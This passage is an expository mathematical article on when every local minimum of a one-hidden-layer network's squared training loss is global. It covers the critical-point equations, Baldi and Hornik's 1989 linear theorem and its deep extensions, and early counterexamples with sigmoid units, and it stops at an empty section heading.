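# When is every local minimum of a one-hidden-layer network's training loss a global minimum?

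## The network, its training loss and the question

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network that passes its input through one or more hidden layers of simple computing units to produce an output. The simplest MLP has one hidden layer. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, so that its outputs come close to the desired outputs, or labels, on a set of examples. The training loss measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The standard training method, gradient descent, starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

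Gradient descent uses only local information, so it can end at weights that no small change improves, even though much better weights exist elsewhere. Since the late 1980s, researchers have asked when a network with one hidden layer has no such suboptimal local minima. A 1989 theorem ruled them out for linear units. In the following years, researchers claimed that having enough hidden units also rules them out for units with curved activation functions, and more than two decades passed before a counterexample appeared.

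### The network and its loss

The input x is a vector of d numbers. Each of the m hidden units has its own vector of d input weights. Unit j forms the weighted sum wⱼ·x and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to the result. The network's output is a weighted sum of what the units produce:

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + v₂σ(w₂·x) + … + vₘσ(wₘ·x)

W stands for all the hidden weights together and v for the m output weights. Most networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each weighted sum. The notation can leave biases out because an extra input that always equals 1 has the same effect as biases in the hidden units, and an extra hidden unit whose output always equals 1 has the same effect as a bias in the output.

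Four activation functions recur in this subject. The linear activation, σ(t) = t, limits the network to linear functions of x. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), increases smoothly from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, increases smoothly from −1 to 1. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), is zero for negative t and equals t for positive t, with a kink at zero.

There are N training examples, and example i pairs an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ. The residual rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is the error on that example, and the empirical squared loss adds up the squares:

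L(W, v) = ½ Σᵢ rᵢ²

Some papers omit the ½ or divide by N, which does not change where the minima are. The loss is called "empirical" to distinguish it from the population loss, the expected squared error over a whole distribution of inputs.

With W fixed, the predictions are linear in v, so minimizing the loss is an ordinary least-squares problem. The loss is convex in v, meaning that the loss halfway between two choices of v never exceeds the average of their two losses, so any local minimum in v is global. Convexity fails once W varies too. Swapping two hidden units, along with their output weights, leaves f unchanged, so the original and swapped settings fit the data equally well. Halfway between them, the two units have identical weights, which usually makes the fit worse.

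Even a network with one linear unit and one example, x = 1 with label 1, has this problem. The first picture in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows its loss, (1 − vw)². The settings v = w = 1 and v = w = −1 both have loss 0, but their midpoint, v = w = 0, has loss 1. The global minima are the points where vw = 1, which form the two separate branches of a hyperbola in the plane of v and w.

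### The two critical-point equations

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero, so that to first order no change helps. The chain rule turns this into two families of equations. A small change in vⱼ changes the prediction on example i in proportion to the output of unit j on that example. Setting the derivative of L with respect to vⱼ to zero therefore gives the output-weight equation, one for each hidden unit j:

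Σᵢ rᵢ σ(wⱼ·xᵢ) = 0

A change in the k-th input weight of unit j acts on the prediction through the slope σ′ of the activation, the input coordinate xᵢₖ and the output weight vⱼ. This gives the hidden-weight equation, one for each unit j and input coordinate k:

vⱼ Σᵢ rᵢ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢₖ = 0

If vⱼ is not zero, we can divide the second equation by it. If vⱼ is zero, the equation holds automatically, because unit j has no influence on the output, so changing its input weights does not affect the loss.

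The N residuals form a vector r in N-dimensional space, and so do the N outputs of each hidden unit. Geometrically, the two equations mean that at a critical point r is orthogonal to every hidden unit's output vector and, for each unit with a nonzero output weight, to the vector of its slopes multiplied, example by example, by any one input coordinate. The output-weight equation alone means that v is the least-squares optimum for the current W, so lowering the loss from a bad critical point requires changing the hidden weights.

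Together, the equations make r orthogonal to every column of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the N predictions with respect to all m(d + 1) weights. Shen (2016), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of the Difficulty in Learning*, writes the condition for a critical point of a network of any depth in this form, as a matrix of derivatives times a vector of errors equal to zero. If the columns span all N dimensions, r must be 0, which is a perfect fit. Shen's theorem builds on this observation.

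For (1 − vw)², the equations reduce to rw = 0 and vr = 0, where r = vw − 1. Either r = 0, which gives the two curves of global minima, or v = w = 0, so the origin is the only other critical point.

All this assumes that σ has a derivative everywhere. The ReLU has none at zero, and the input to a hidden unit may well be exactly zero on some training example. Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2024), in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, therefore formulate separate conditions for a stationary point that also cover this case.

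### Minima, saddles and spurious minima

A local minimum is a point whose loss is no higher than that of any other point in some neighbourhood. It is strict if every other point in some neighbourhood has higher loss, and flat otherwise. Every global minimum is therefore also a local minimum. A local minimum is spurious if its loss is above the global minimum; many papers call such minima "suboptimal" or "bad". A saddle point is a critical point with points of both lower and higher loss arbitrarily close by.

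The loss (1 − vw)² has a saddle at the origin, where it equals 1. Along the line v = w = t it is (1 − t²)², which is below 1 for small nonzero t, and along v = −w = t it is (1 + t²)², which is above 1. The global minima form the curves vw = 1, so each minimum is flat in the direction of its curve. The loss has no spurious local minimum, although it is far from convex.

Changing the activation function is enough to create a spurious local minimum. Sun and colleagues keep the single unit and the single example, with label 1, but take σ(t) = −(t − 1)²/8, a downward parabola with maximum 0 at t = 1. At v = w = 1 the output is 0 and the loss is 1. For any nearby weights, v is still positive, so the output v·σ(w) is at most 0 and the loss is at least 1. This local minimum is spurious because v = −8 and w = 0 fit the label exactly. It is also flat, because the loss stays at 1 when v alone changes.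 Both critical-point equations hold there with a residual of −1, since the activation and its slope are both zero at 1.

### Exact learning, and two assumptions close to it

Shen defines a finite exact approximator as a function that agrees with the true input-output mapping on every given sample. Exact learning is the assumption that the network is such an approximator for some setting of its weights. The minimum loss is then zero, so a point is a global minimum exactly when all its residuals are zero. The assumption does not rule out spurious local minima, since the parabola example satisfies it and still has one.

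Two other assumptions often appear in its place. One is that the network can fit any labels on the given inputs. This depends on the inputs, the activation and the width, but not on the actual labels. For example, a network with one tanh unit and biases fits the labels 0, 1 and 2 exactly on the inputs 0, 1 and 2, with hidden weight 1, hidden bias −1, output bias 1 and output weight 1/tanh(1), about 1.31. It cannot fit the labels 0, 2 and 1, because tanh is increasing and a single unit can produce only a rising, falling or constant sequence. Exact learning therefore holds for the first set of labels, although the network cannot fit every set. Shen notes that a network with enough sigmoid or tanh units can fit any finite sample. Results for over-parameterised networks, which have more units than an exact fit needs, usually rely on this stronger property.

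The other assumption is that the labels come from a network of the same kind, often called the teacher, which a second network, the student, has to copy. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies such a case, with two student units and two teacher units. The lowest loss is zero because the student can have the same weights as the teacher. On a finite training set, this assumption adds little to exact learning, since any weights that fit the labels define a teacher that could have produced them. It matters for the population loss, where the student has to fit the labels on a continuum of inputs. No network of fixed width can fit arbitrary labels there, but the teacher's weights give a perfect fit.

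### A lowest value that no weights reach

A global minimum exists only if some setting of the weights attains the infimum of the loss. Shen points out that there may be no such setting with sigmoid-like units, because their outputs stay bounded, so the loss need not grow as the hidden weights grow.

*Best k-layer neural network approximations* (Lim, Michałek and Qi, 2019) gives the example of labels 0, 2, 1 on the inputs 0, 1, 2. The best non-decreasing fit to these labels is 0, 1.5, 1.5, with a summed squared error of 0.5. A tanh unit can get arbitrarily close to this fit by becoming an ever steeper step between the first two inputs, but it can't reach it, because a tanh unit with equal outputs on the last two inputs is constant. Lim and colleagues show that the same happens for all labels close enough to these. They also prove that whenever no weights attain the infimum of the loss, any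 sequence of weights whose loss approaches it must be unbounded. If the sequence were bounded, a subsequence would converge to some setting of the weights, and by continuity that setting would attain the infimum.

A perfect fit can be unattainable in the same way. Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova (2026), in *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks*, consider the activation tᵏ, a straight line with nonzero slope as the target, and the population loss on an interval. The loss can come arbitrarily close to zero at every width, but it reaches zero only if the network has at least k hidden units. For example, when k = 2, a network with one hidden unit can compute (n/2)(1 + x/n)² − n/2 = x + x²/(2n). This tends to the line x as n grows, but the output weight n/2 and the output bias −n/2 diverge.

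Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, describe a general way for networks with smooth activations to approach a function they cannot represent. Two hidden units with nearly equal weights and huge output weights of opposite sign produce the difference n[σ(t + 1/n) − σ(t)]. As n grows, this tends to the derivative σ′, which in general no network of the same size can represent. With ReLU units the limit is a jump from 0 to 1, which is easier to rule out. Le, Riccietti and Gribonval (2023), in *Does a sparse ReLU network training problem always admit an optimum?*, proved that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with one output attains its lowest squared loss on every finite data set, even when some of its weights must stay at zero. This does not extend to two outputs, since Lim and colleagues constructed a data set of six examples with two-dimensional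 labels on which two ReLU units can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero but never to zero.

If the loss has no global minimum, every local minimum is spurious by definition, and any descent that brings the loss towards its infimum sends the weights to infinity. Exact learning avoids this problem by assuming that some choice of weights gives zero loss.

### What the answer means for gradient descent

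If every local minimum is global, gradient descent that settles at a local minimum has found the best fit to the training data, whatever its random start. The question does not cover how long training takes or how well the fitted network performs on new data.

Gradient descent can converge to a saddle instead of a local minimum, so a separate argument is needed to show that this is unlikely. On (1 − vw)², gradient descent with small steps converges to the saddle at the origin if it starts exactly on the line v = −w, but a random start has probability zero of lying on that line. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proves the general version for strict saddles, where the matrix of second derivatives has a negative eigenvalue: from a random start, gradient descent converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero. The proof requires a bound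 on how fast the gradient can change and a step size small enough for that bound. Neural network losses often have no such bound, and even the second derivatives of (1 − vw)² grow without limit. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) fills part of this gap by proving a property that the saddle argument uses. For sigmoid, tanh and ReLU networks and almost every step size, a gradient step cannot map a set of starting points of positive volume to a set of volume zero.

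Gradient descent can converge to a saddle that is not strict. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025) gives the example of x³, where descent with small steps from a small positive start converges to the critical point 0, although the function is lower just beyond it. The survey *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) notes that even when all saddles are strict, convergence with probability one can be slow.

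## Linear hidden units: Baldi and Hornik's theorem of 1989

By the late 1980s, many people who trained networks in simulations believed that local minima were not a serious obstacle to gradient descent, but no theorem supported them. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, studied the simplest case, in which the hidden units are linear. Multiplying the two layers of weights together turns such a network into ordinary linear regression. Training the two layers is still harder than regression because the loss is not convex in both layers at once, as the example (1 − vw)² shows.

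A narrow hidden layer makes the problem harder still. Take d inputs, d outputs and m < d hidden units, with the hidden weights in an m × d matrix W and the output weights in a d × m matrix V, so that f(x) = VWx. The product R = VW can be any d × d matrix of rank at most m, that is, any whose outputs span at most m dimensions. These matrices do not form a convex set. For example, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) both have rank one, but their average has rank two, so a network with one hidden unit can compute either of them but not the average. The problem is therefore not convex, and Baldi and Lu (2011), in *Complex-Valued Autoencoders*, warn against the common belief that it must be because the network is linear and the error quadratic.

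### The theorem

Let the N inputs be the columns of a matrix X and the N label vectors the columns of Y. Baldi and Hornik leave out the factor ½, so the loss is ‖Y − VWX‖², the sum of all the squared errors. For data with mean zero, XXᵀ is N times the covariance matrix of the inputs.

If XXᵀ is invertible, regression with no limit on the rank has a unique solution, B = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹. Its predictions are Ŷ = BX, and their covariance matrix is C = ŶŶᵀ. Each eigenvalue of C is the sum of the squared components of the predictions along its eigenvector.

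The theorem assumes that XXᵀ is invertible and that C has d distinct positive eigenvalues, λ₁ > λ₂ > … > λ_d > 0. The hidden layer has m ≤ d units, and the interesting case is m < d. Under these assumptions, every local minimum of the loss is global, and every other critical point is a saddle. The best product R is unique, but the best weights are not, since replacing V by VG and W by G⁻¹W for any invertible m × m matrix G leaves R unchanged.

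Baldi and Hornik considered the assumptions mild. Random data satisfy them with probability one, and adding a little noise to other data makes C invertible with distinct eigenvalues.

### Critical points and eigenvectors

With linear units the slope σ′ is always 1, so the two families of critical-point equations become matrix equations. Let D = (VWX − Y)Xᵀ, where each entry is the product of a residual and an input coordinate, summed over all examples. The hidden-weight equation is then VᵀD = 0, and the output-weight equation is DWᵀ = 0.

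Suppose first that V has full rank m. Solving VᵀD = 0 for W gives W = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀB, and therefore

VW = PB, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix P is the orthogonal projection onto the m-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of V. At a critical point, the network's predictions are therefore those of the unrestricted regression, projected onto this subspace. The remaining question is which subspaces are possible.

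Multiplying the other equation by Vᵀ on the right and substituting VW = PB gives PCP = CP. Since PCP is symmetric, CP is too, so CP = PC. If u is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ, then C(Pu) = P(Cu) = λPu, so Pu is either zero or an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are distinct, so Pu is a multiple of u, and because P is a projection, that multiple is 0 or 1. Each eigenvector of C therefore lies either in the subspace or at right angles to it, so the subspace is the span of m of the d eigenvectors. Conversely, every choice of m eigenvectors gives a critical point.

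The loss at such a point follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The projected predictions PŶ are orthogonal to the errors that remain, so the loss is ‖Y‖² − ‖PŶ‖², and ‖PŶ‖² is the sum of the eigenvalues that belong to the chosen eigenvectors:

loss = ‖Y‖² − (sum of the m chosen eigenvalues)

The first term is the total variance of the outputs, again without dividing by N. With d = 10 and m = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten eigenvalues, and choosing λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ gives the lowest loss. According to the theorem, the other 119 choices all give saddles.

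### A way down from every other critical point

If the chosen set is not the top m, it contains some eigenvector u, with eigenvalue λ, while leaving out another, u′, with a larger eigenvalue λ′. Baldi and Hornik tilt u slightly towards u′. They replace it by (u + εu′)/√(1 + ε²), which is a rotation through an angle θ with tan θ = ε, and refit the hidden weights to the tilted subspace. The formula ‖Y‖² − ‖PŶ‖² holds for any subspace once W is the best fit for it, so the change in the loss is easy to compute. The direction u contributed λ to the sum, and the tilted direction contributes λcos²θ + λ′sin²θ. The loss therefore falls by

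(λ′ − λ) sin²θ.

This is positive for every small nonzero angle, and small angles change the weights only slightly, so the point is not a local minimum. It is not a local maximum either, because the loss is strictly convex in W when V is fixed. The point is therefore a saddle. The drop is second order in θ, as it must be where the gradient is zero.

At a saddle, each pair of a chosen eigenvector and an omitted one with a larger eigenvalue gives a separate direction in which the loss decreases. With one hidden unit, the saddle at the k-th largest eigenvalue has k − 1 such directions. In *Linear Learning*, a conference paper that extends the theorem, Baldi points out that saddles with lower loss are harder to escape because they have fewer of these directions.

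Critical points where V has rank below m need a different argument. Some combination of the hidden units then does not affect the output, so a small change to the corresponding part of W can give W full rank without changing the loss. For such a W, the loss is strictly convex in V and the best V has full rank. The current V has lower rank, so a small step towards the best V lowers the loss.

A global minimum exists because the matrices of rank at most m form a closed set and the loss grows without bound as the product R does. This minimum must be a critical point, and the only critical points not yet ruled out are those that use the top m eigenvectors.

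### An autoencoder with one hidden unit

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, so the labels are the inputs. A narrow hidden layer forces it to compress them. In this example, the network has a single hidden unit with input weights w and output weights v, and the two training examples are (2, 0) and (0, 1), so XXᵀ = diag(4, 1). The unrestricted regression copies its input, so B is the identity matrix and C is also diag(4, 1), with eigenvalues 4 and 1 along the two coordinate axes. The total ‖Y‖² is 4 + 1 = 5.

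By the formula, choosing the eigenvalue 4 gives a loss of 5 − 4 = 1, and choosing the eigenvalue 1 gives 5 − 1 = 4. The only critical point of lower rank has all weights equal to zero and a loss of 5.

The first network keeps the first coordinate and outputs zero for the second, so it reproduces (2, 0) and maps (0, 1) to (0, 0), with a squared error of 1. The second network reproduces (0, 1) and maps (2, 0) to (0, 0), with a squared error of 4. The zero network maps both points to (0, 0), with a squared error of 5.

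At the critical point with loss 4, v and w are both (0, 1). Rotating both to (sin θ, cos θ) gives the loss

5 − (4 sin²θ + cos²θ) = 4 − 3 sin²θ,

which falls from 4 to 3.25 at 30 degrees and to the global minimum of 1 at 90 degrees. Changing the length instead, to v = w = (0, s), gives 4 + (1 − s²)², which is higher on both sides of s = 1. The point has lower and higher neighbours and is a saddle. So is the origin, where v = w = (t, 0) gives 1 + 4(1 − t²)² and v = −w = (t, 0) gives 1 + 4(1 + t²)².

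The global minimum is flat in one direction, because v = (c, 0) and w = (1/c, 0) compute the same function for every nonzero c. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (2026) computes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, for linear autoencoders of this kind and finds a zero eigenvalue for this rescaling. In the example above, the loss curves upwards in every other direction.

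### Principal components, with or without a perfect fit

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard method for compressing data. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. It keeps only the coordinates along the first few directions, which are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues. The best linear autoencoder with m hidden units therefore projects every input onto the first m principal directions. When the labels differ from the inputs, the best network does the regression first and then applies PCA to the regression's predictions.

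A hidden unit need not correspond to a single component, since any invertible matrix G can mix the components. Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to end with a rather random-looking mixture. They thought this was why earlier simulations with autoencoders had not revealed the link to PCA, and why the work seemed evenly spread over the hidden units.

The theorem holds without exact learning. The lowest loss is the error ‖Y‖² − ‖Ŷ‖² that no linear function can remove, plus the sum of the eigenvalues that the narrow layer leaves out. In the autoencoder example, the first term is 0 and the second is 1. The assumptions of 1989 rule out exact learning whenever m < d, because all the eigenvalues are positive and some are left out. The absence of spurious local minima comes from the way the two matrices multiply.

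The result also does not depend on the training set being finite. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) restates the case of one hidden unit for an arbitrary distribution of inputs. The global minimum of both the population loss and the empirical loss points along the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix.

### Deeper networks and weaker assumptions

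Baldi and Hornik's 1995 survey, *Learning in Linear Neural Networks*, covers generalization and unsupervised learning as well as the shape of the loss. Most later work on the theorem itself concerned depth. Baldi and Hornik had already stated in 1989, without proof, that its main features hold for linear networks with several hidden layers. Baldi argues for this in *Linear Learning* by cutting the deep network at its narrowest layer and multiplying together the weight matrices on each side, which leaves a network with one hidden layer. Any two matrices of the right shape can be factored into the deep network's layers, so the local minima of the two networks should correspond.

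That argument has a gap. Because a local minimum concerns only small changes to the weights, the proof must also show that every small change to the product of the layers' matrices can be produced by small changes to the individual layers. This can fail when a layer has lost rank. For example, suppose the network has one hidden unit with nonzero input weights w and output weights V = 0, so the product is the zero matrix. Small changes to these weights give only products whose rows are nearly parallel to w, but there are arbitrarily small rank-one matrices with rows in any other direction.

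Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved the deep case, which the paper treated as a conjecture. The proof covers any depth and any widths, so the hidden layers need not be narrow and the numbers of inputs and outputs need not match. It still requires that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, that there are no more outputs than inputs, and that C has distinct eigenvalues.

Kawaguchi also found that deep linear networks can have a kind of saddle that shallow ones don't. With one hidden layer, the Hessian at every saddle has a negative eigenvalue. Such saddles are called strict, and gradient descent from a random start avoids them under the conditions of Lee and colleagues. With two or more hidden layers, the Hessian at some saddles has no negative eigenvalue. For example, the loss (1 − abc)² of a chain of three weights has such a saddle at the origin. All its second derivatives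 are zero there, but the loss falls to (1 − t³)² when all three weights equal a small positive t.

The proof was long and relied on detailed information about the Hessian. Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, gave a simpler proof that requires X and Y to have full row rank but does not require distinct eigenvalues. They start from any local minimum and move it slightly, without changing the loss, until the product of all the layers has the highest rank the widths allow. Small changes to the layers can then produce any small change to the product that the widths allow. The original local minimum therefore has the same loss as a local minimum of regression over matrices of limited rank, and they show that every local minimum of that regression problem is global.

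Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, dropped the assumptions on the data and allowed any convex differentiable loss in place of the squared error, but they required every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. This is the opposite of Baldi and Hornik's narrow case. Networks with a single output always meet the condition.

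For one hidden layer and one output, Baldi and Hornik's idea gives a short proof. The hidden-weight equation is vⱼ Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ = 0. If some vⱼ is not zero, then Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ = 0, which is the condition for the best linear regression, so the point is a global minimum. If all the vⱼ are zero, the output is zero whatever the hidden weights are, so small changes to the hidden weights leave the loss unchanged. If the original point is a local minimum, the nearby points reached by these changes are too. Each of them must satisfy the output-weight equation, wⱼ · Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ = 0, for its own wⱼ. Only the zero vector is orthogonal to every wⱼ in a small ball, so again Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ = 0. The same steps work for any convex differentiable loss if rᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i.

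If the loss is not differentiable, a local minimum need not be global. Laurent and von Brecht give an example with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs p and q, in which the loss is, up to a constant, |p| + max(0, 1 − q). Its lowest value is 0, reached at p = 0 and q = 1. Let the input be 1, the hidden weight w and the output weights (a, b), so that p = wa and q = wb. Near w = 0, a = 1, b = 0, the loss is |wa| + 1 − wb. Since a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, |wa| is at least wb, so the loss is never below 1 there and the point is a spurious local minimum.

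The remaining case was a narrow hidden layer with no conditions on the data. In *Depth creates no more spurious local minima*, Zhang (2019) proved that for any convex differentiable loss, a deep linear network has a spurious local minimum exactly when the network with one hidden layer as wide as its narrowest layer has one. The main step is to show that any spurious local minimum must have full rank at the narrowest layer. For the squared loss, Zhang combined this equivalence with an earlier theorem on one hidden layer to remove every assumption on X and Y, so the result allows repeated eigenvalues, linearly dependent inputs and arbitrary widths. Zhang left open whether the narrow case extends to other convex losses.

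Later work has kept the classification by eigenvectors. The 2025 survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* labels each critical point with a string of zeros and ones that shows which directions the network has learned. Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network*, gave a new geometric proof for networks of any depth. It allows repeated eigenvalues and assumes only that the input features are linearly independent, which is the 1989 condition on XXᵀ. Zhang's theorem assumes even less. The new step is to continue Baldi and Hornik's small tilt of an eigenvector until it reaches the better eigenvector. The loss falls by the same sin²θ formula throughout the rotation, as it does from 4 to 1 in the autoencoder example. This gives a descending path from every saddle to a global minimum.

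Baldi and Hornik also study the set of all products PB, where P is any projection of allowed rank. This set contains every critical point. In their simulations on random data, gradient descent approached the set within 2,000 steps, then moved along it as the loss kept falling, and did not stop at any saddle.

### What linear units leave out

Even for linear networks, the guarantee depends on every weight being free to vary independently. Baldi had already conjectured in *Linear Learning* that fixing some connections in a network with a hidden layer could create local minima, and Baldi and Lu list as a misconception the belief that linear networks never have local minima.

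Tying the weights can also create spurious local minima. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) finds them in autoencoders whose output weights must equal their input weights, when the data leave some input directions unused. The smallest case has one hidden unit with weights (a, b) on both sides and the single example (1, 0). The loss is (1 − a²)² + a²b², which is zero at a = 1, b = 0, so exact learning holds. At a = 0, b = 2 the loss is 1, and for nearby b and small a it is 1 + a²(b² − 2) + a⁴, which is at least 1. This point is therefore a spurious local minimum, caused by the large weight b along the unused direction. Zhang's theorem rules out such a point when the input and output weights are separate.

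The larger limitation is that a linear network computes only linear functions, however many units or layers it has. *A solvable high-dimensional model* describes data with a hidden direction that cannot be detected from the covariance matrix. A linear autoencoder recovers nothing of that direction, but nonlinear autoencoders can learn it.

In these theorems, width matters only because it limits the rank of R. Once the hidden layer is as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, R can be any matrix, and adding units does not let the network compute anything new. With one output, a single hidden unit is enough to reach the best possible loss. Since the loss has no spurious local minima at any width, the theorems cannot explain why wide networks are easier to train than narrow ones in practice. Sun and colleagues make this point about the whole line of work.

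The proof fails at its first step when the activation function is curved. The prediction is no longer linear in the hidden weights, so fitting them with V fixed is not a linear least-squares problem, and the two layers do not combine into a single matrix restricted only in rank. The parabola unit has a spurious local minimum with a single example, and Ibragimov and colleagues find spurious local minima for cubic units even when the target is a straight line. Baldi and Hornik did not claim that their result held for curved activations, and they expected a rigorous extension to sigmoid units to be more difficult.

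## The claim that one hidden unit per example is enough, 1989 to 1995

### A single sigmoid unit

The smallest step beyond linear units is one curved unit that produces the output directly, f(x) = σ(w·x), with no hidden layer and no output weight. In the late 1980s it was a common belief that this model has no spurious local minima, because fitting it resembles ordinary least squares. Sontag and Sussmann (1989), in *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, called this "folk knowledge" and gave a counterexample. (Backpropagation is the procedure that computes the gradient layer by layer, and the name often stood for gradient training as a whole.)

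Their network is a tanh unit with five weights, trained on 125 examples that all have label 1. Every input coordinate is 1 or −1. Five input vectors appear 15 times each, and their negatives appear once each. Since tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), an input −x with label 1 produces the same error as the input x with label −1. Each of the five vectors therefore in effect has label 1 fifteen times and label −1 once, and the best output for it is the average, (15 − 1)/16 = 0.875. Setting all five weights to about 1.35 gives this output for all five vectors.

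The other 45 examples repeat one more vector, and at these weights the unit's error on it is almost 2, the largest possible. The tanh curve is so flat there that small changes to the weights barely affect this error, but they increase the errors on the other 80 examples. A local minimum therefore lies very close to these weights. Its sum of squared errors is about 199, whereas setting all the weights to zero gives 125.

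*Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, 1996) showed how numerous such minima can be. One of its examples has a sigmoid unit with a single weight w and two training examples, one with input 10 and label 0.55 and the other with input 0.7 and label 0.25. The unit fits the first example at w ≈ 0.02 and the second at w ≈ −1.57. At w = −1.57, the weighted sum for the first example is −15.7, where the sigmoid is nearly flat and close to 0, so the squared error on that example stays at about 0.30. The total error has a local minimum there. As w increases, the total rises to about 0.32, then falls to its global minimum of about 0.064 near w = 0.013.

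With one weight, each example added at a more extreme scale adds one local minimum. With d weights, Auer and colleagues give each example a single nonzero coordinate, so the loss is a sum of d functions of one weight each. Any combination of these functions' local minima is a local minimum of the sum, so N examples can produce ⌊N/d⌋ᵈ local minima, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Ten examples and two weights give 25, and 100 examples and 20 weights give 5²⁰, about 95 trillion. Auer and colleagues left open whether the number also grows exponentially for natural data.

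No single unit can fit any of these data sets exactly. If an exact fit w* exists and σ′ is positive everywhere, the spurious minima disappear. Take any other weights w, let uᵢ = (w − w*)·xᵢ, and follow the line w* + a(w − w*) outwards from w*. The derivative of the loss along it is

dL/da = Σᵢ [σ(w*·xᵢ + auᵢ) − σ(w*·xᵢ)] σ′(w*·xᵢ + auᵢ) uᵢ.

For a > 0, the bracket has the same sign as uᵢ, so every term with uᵢ ≠ 0 is positive. At w, where a = 1, a small step towards w* therefore lowers the loss unless every uᵢ is zero, in which case w also fits the data.

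Auer and colleagues state their version for any monotone activation, but the conclusion needs a strictly increasing one. The clipped activation, which is 0 for t < 0, t for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 and 1 for t > 1, gives a counterexample with a single training example x = 1 and label ½. The weight w = ½ fits it exactly. The output is 0 at w = −1 and for all nearby w, so the loss is constant there and w = −1 is a spurious local minimum.

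A single unit has no spurious local minima when it can fit the data exactly. For this reason, Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Almost All Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, consider spurious minima of little interest when the network cannot fit the data. The single-unit proof does not extend to a hidden layer, because the outputs of some hidden units rise and others fall along the line to an exact solution, and their weighted sum can move away from the label before it comes back.

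### Linearly independent inputs

In *On the problem of local minima in backpropagation*, Gori and Tesi (1992) looked for conditions on the network and the data that rule out spurious local minima. In the simplest case, the N input vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires N ≤ d, where d includes the constant input that supplies the biases. The activation's slope must also never be zero, which is true of the sigmoid and tanh but not the ReLU.

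With one output, the two critical-point equations give a short proof. Suppose that some output weight vⱼ is not zero. Dividing the hidden-weight equation by it leaves

Σᵢ rᵢ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ = 0.

This is a weighted sum of linearly independent vectors, so each coefficient rᵢσ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) must be zero. The slopes σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) are nonzero, so every residual rᵢ is zero and the network fits the data exactly.

Now suppose that all the output weights are zero but some residual is not. The hidden weights then have no effect on the loss. Let g(w) = Σᵢ rᵢσ(w·xᵢ), which is the derivative of the loss with respect to v₁ when unit 1 has input weights w. The gradient of g is Σᵢ rᵢσ′(w·xᵢ)xᵢ, which is nonzero because the xᵢ are linearly independent. An arbitrarily small change to w₁ therefore makes g nonzero, and giving v₁ a small value of the opposite sign to g then lowers the loss. Both changes can be arbitrarily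 small, so the original point was not a local minimum.

Every local minimum is therefore an exact fit, for any labels and any number of hidden units. However, a local minimum may not exist. For example, a single sigmoid unit always gives outputs of the same sign, so for two examples with labels 1 and −1, the sum of squared errors can approach 1 but never reach it, and the loss has no local minimum.

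With several outputs, each example's residual rᵢ is a vector, and so are each hidden unit's output weights vⱼ. The same division step now gives only vⱼ·rᵢ = 0 for every unit and example. The residuals must be zero if the vectors vⱼ span the output space, which requires at least as many hidden units as outputs. Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, similarly proved that, for networks of any depth, a critical point is a global minimum if the inputs are linearly independent and every weight matrix after the first has full column rank. They could not rule out spurious local minima where the rank is lower, but they conjectured that there are none.

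When the inputs are linearly independent, a network with one hidden layer has no spurious local minima, even at low rank or with fewer hidden units than outputs. This follows from Zhang's theorem on linear networks. Small changes to W can produce any small change in the hidden units' outputs, independently for each unit and each example, so these outputs can act as free variables. If S is the m × N matrix of these outputs, the predictions are VS. These are the predictions of a linear network with hidden weights S, in which input number i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. A local minimum of the original network is also a local minimum of this linear one, and Zhang proved that all local minima of such a linear network are global, for any labels and any width.

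The condition N ≤ d severely limits the result. A network for 28 by 28 pixel images has 784 inputs and a bias, so the argument covers at most 785 training images. Gori and Tesi's general theorem does not have this limit, but it requires a condition on the error signals at the critical point itself. According to Nguyen and Hein, Gori and Tesi admitted that it was "quite hard to understand its practical meaning".

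### One hidden unit per example

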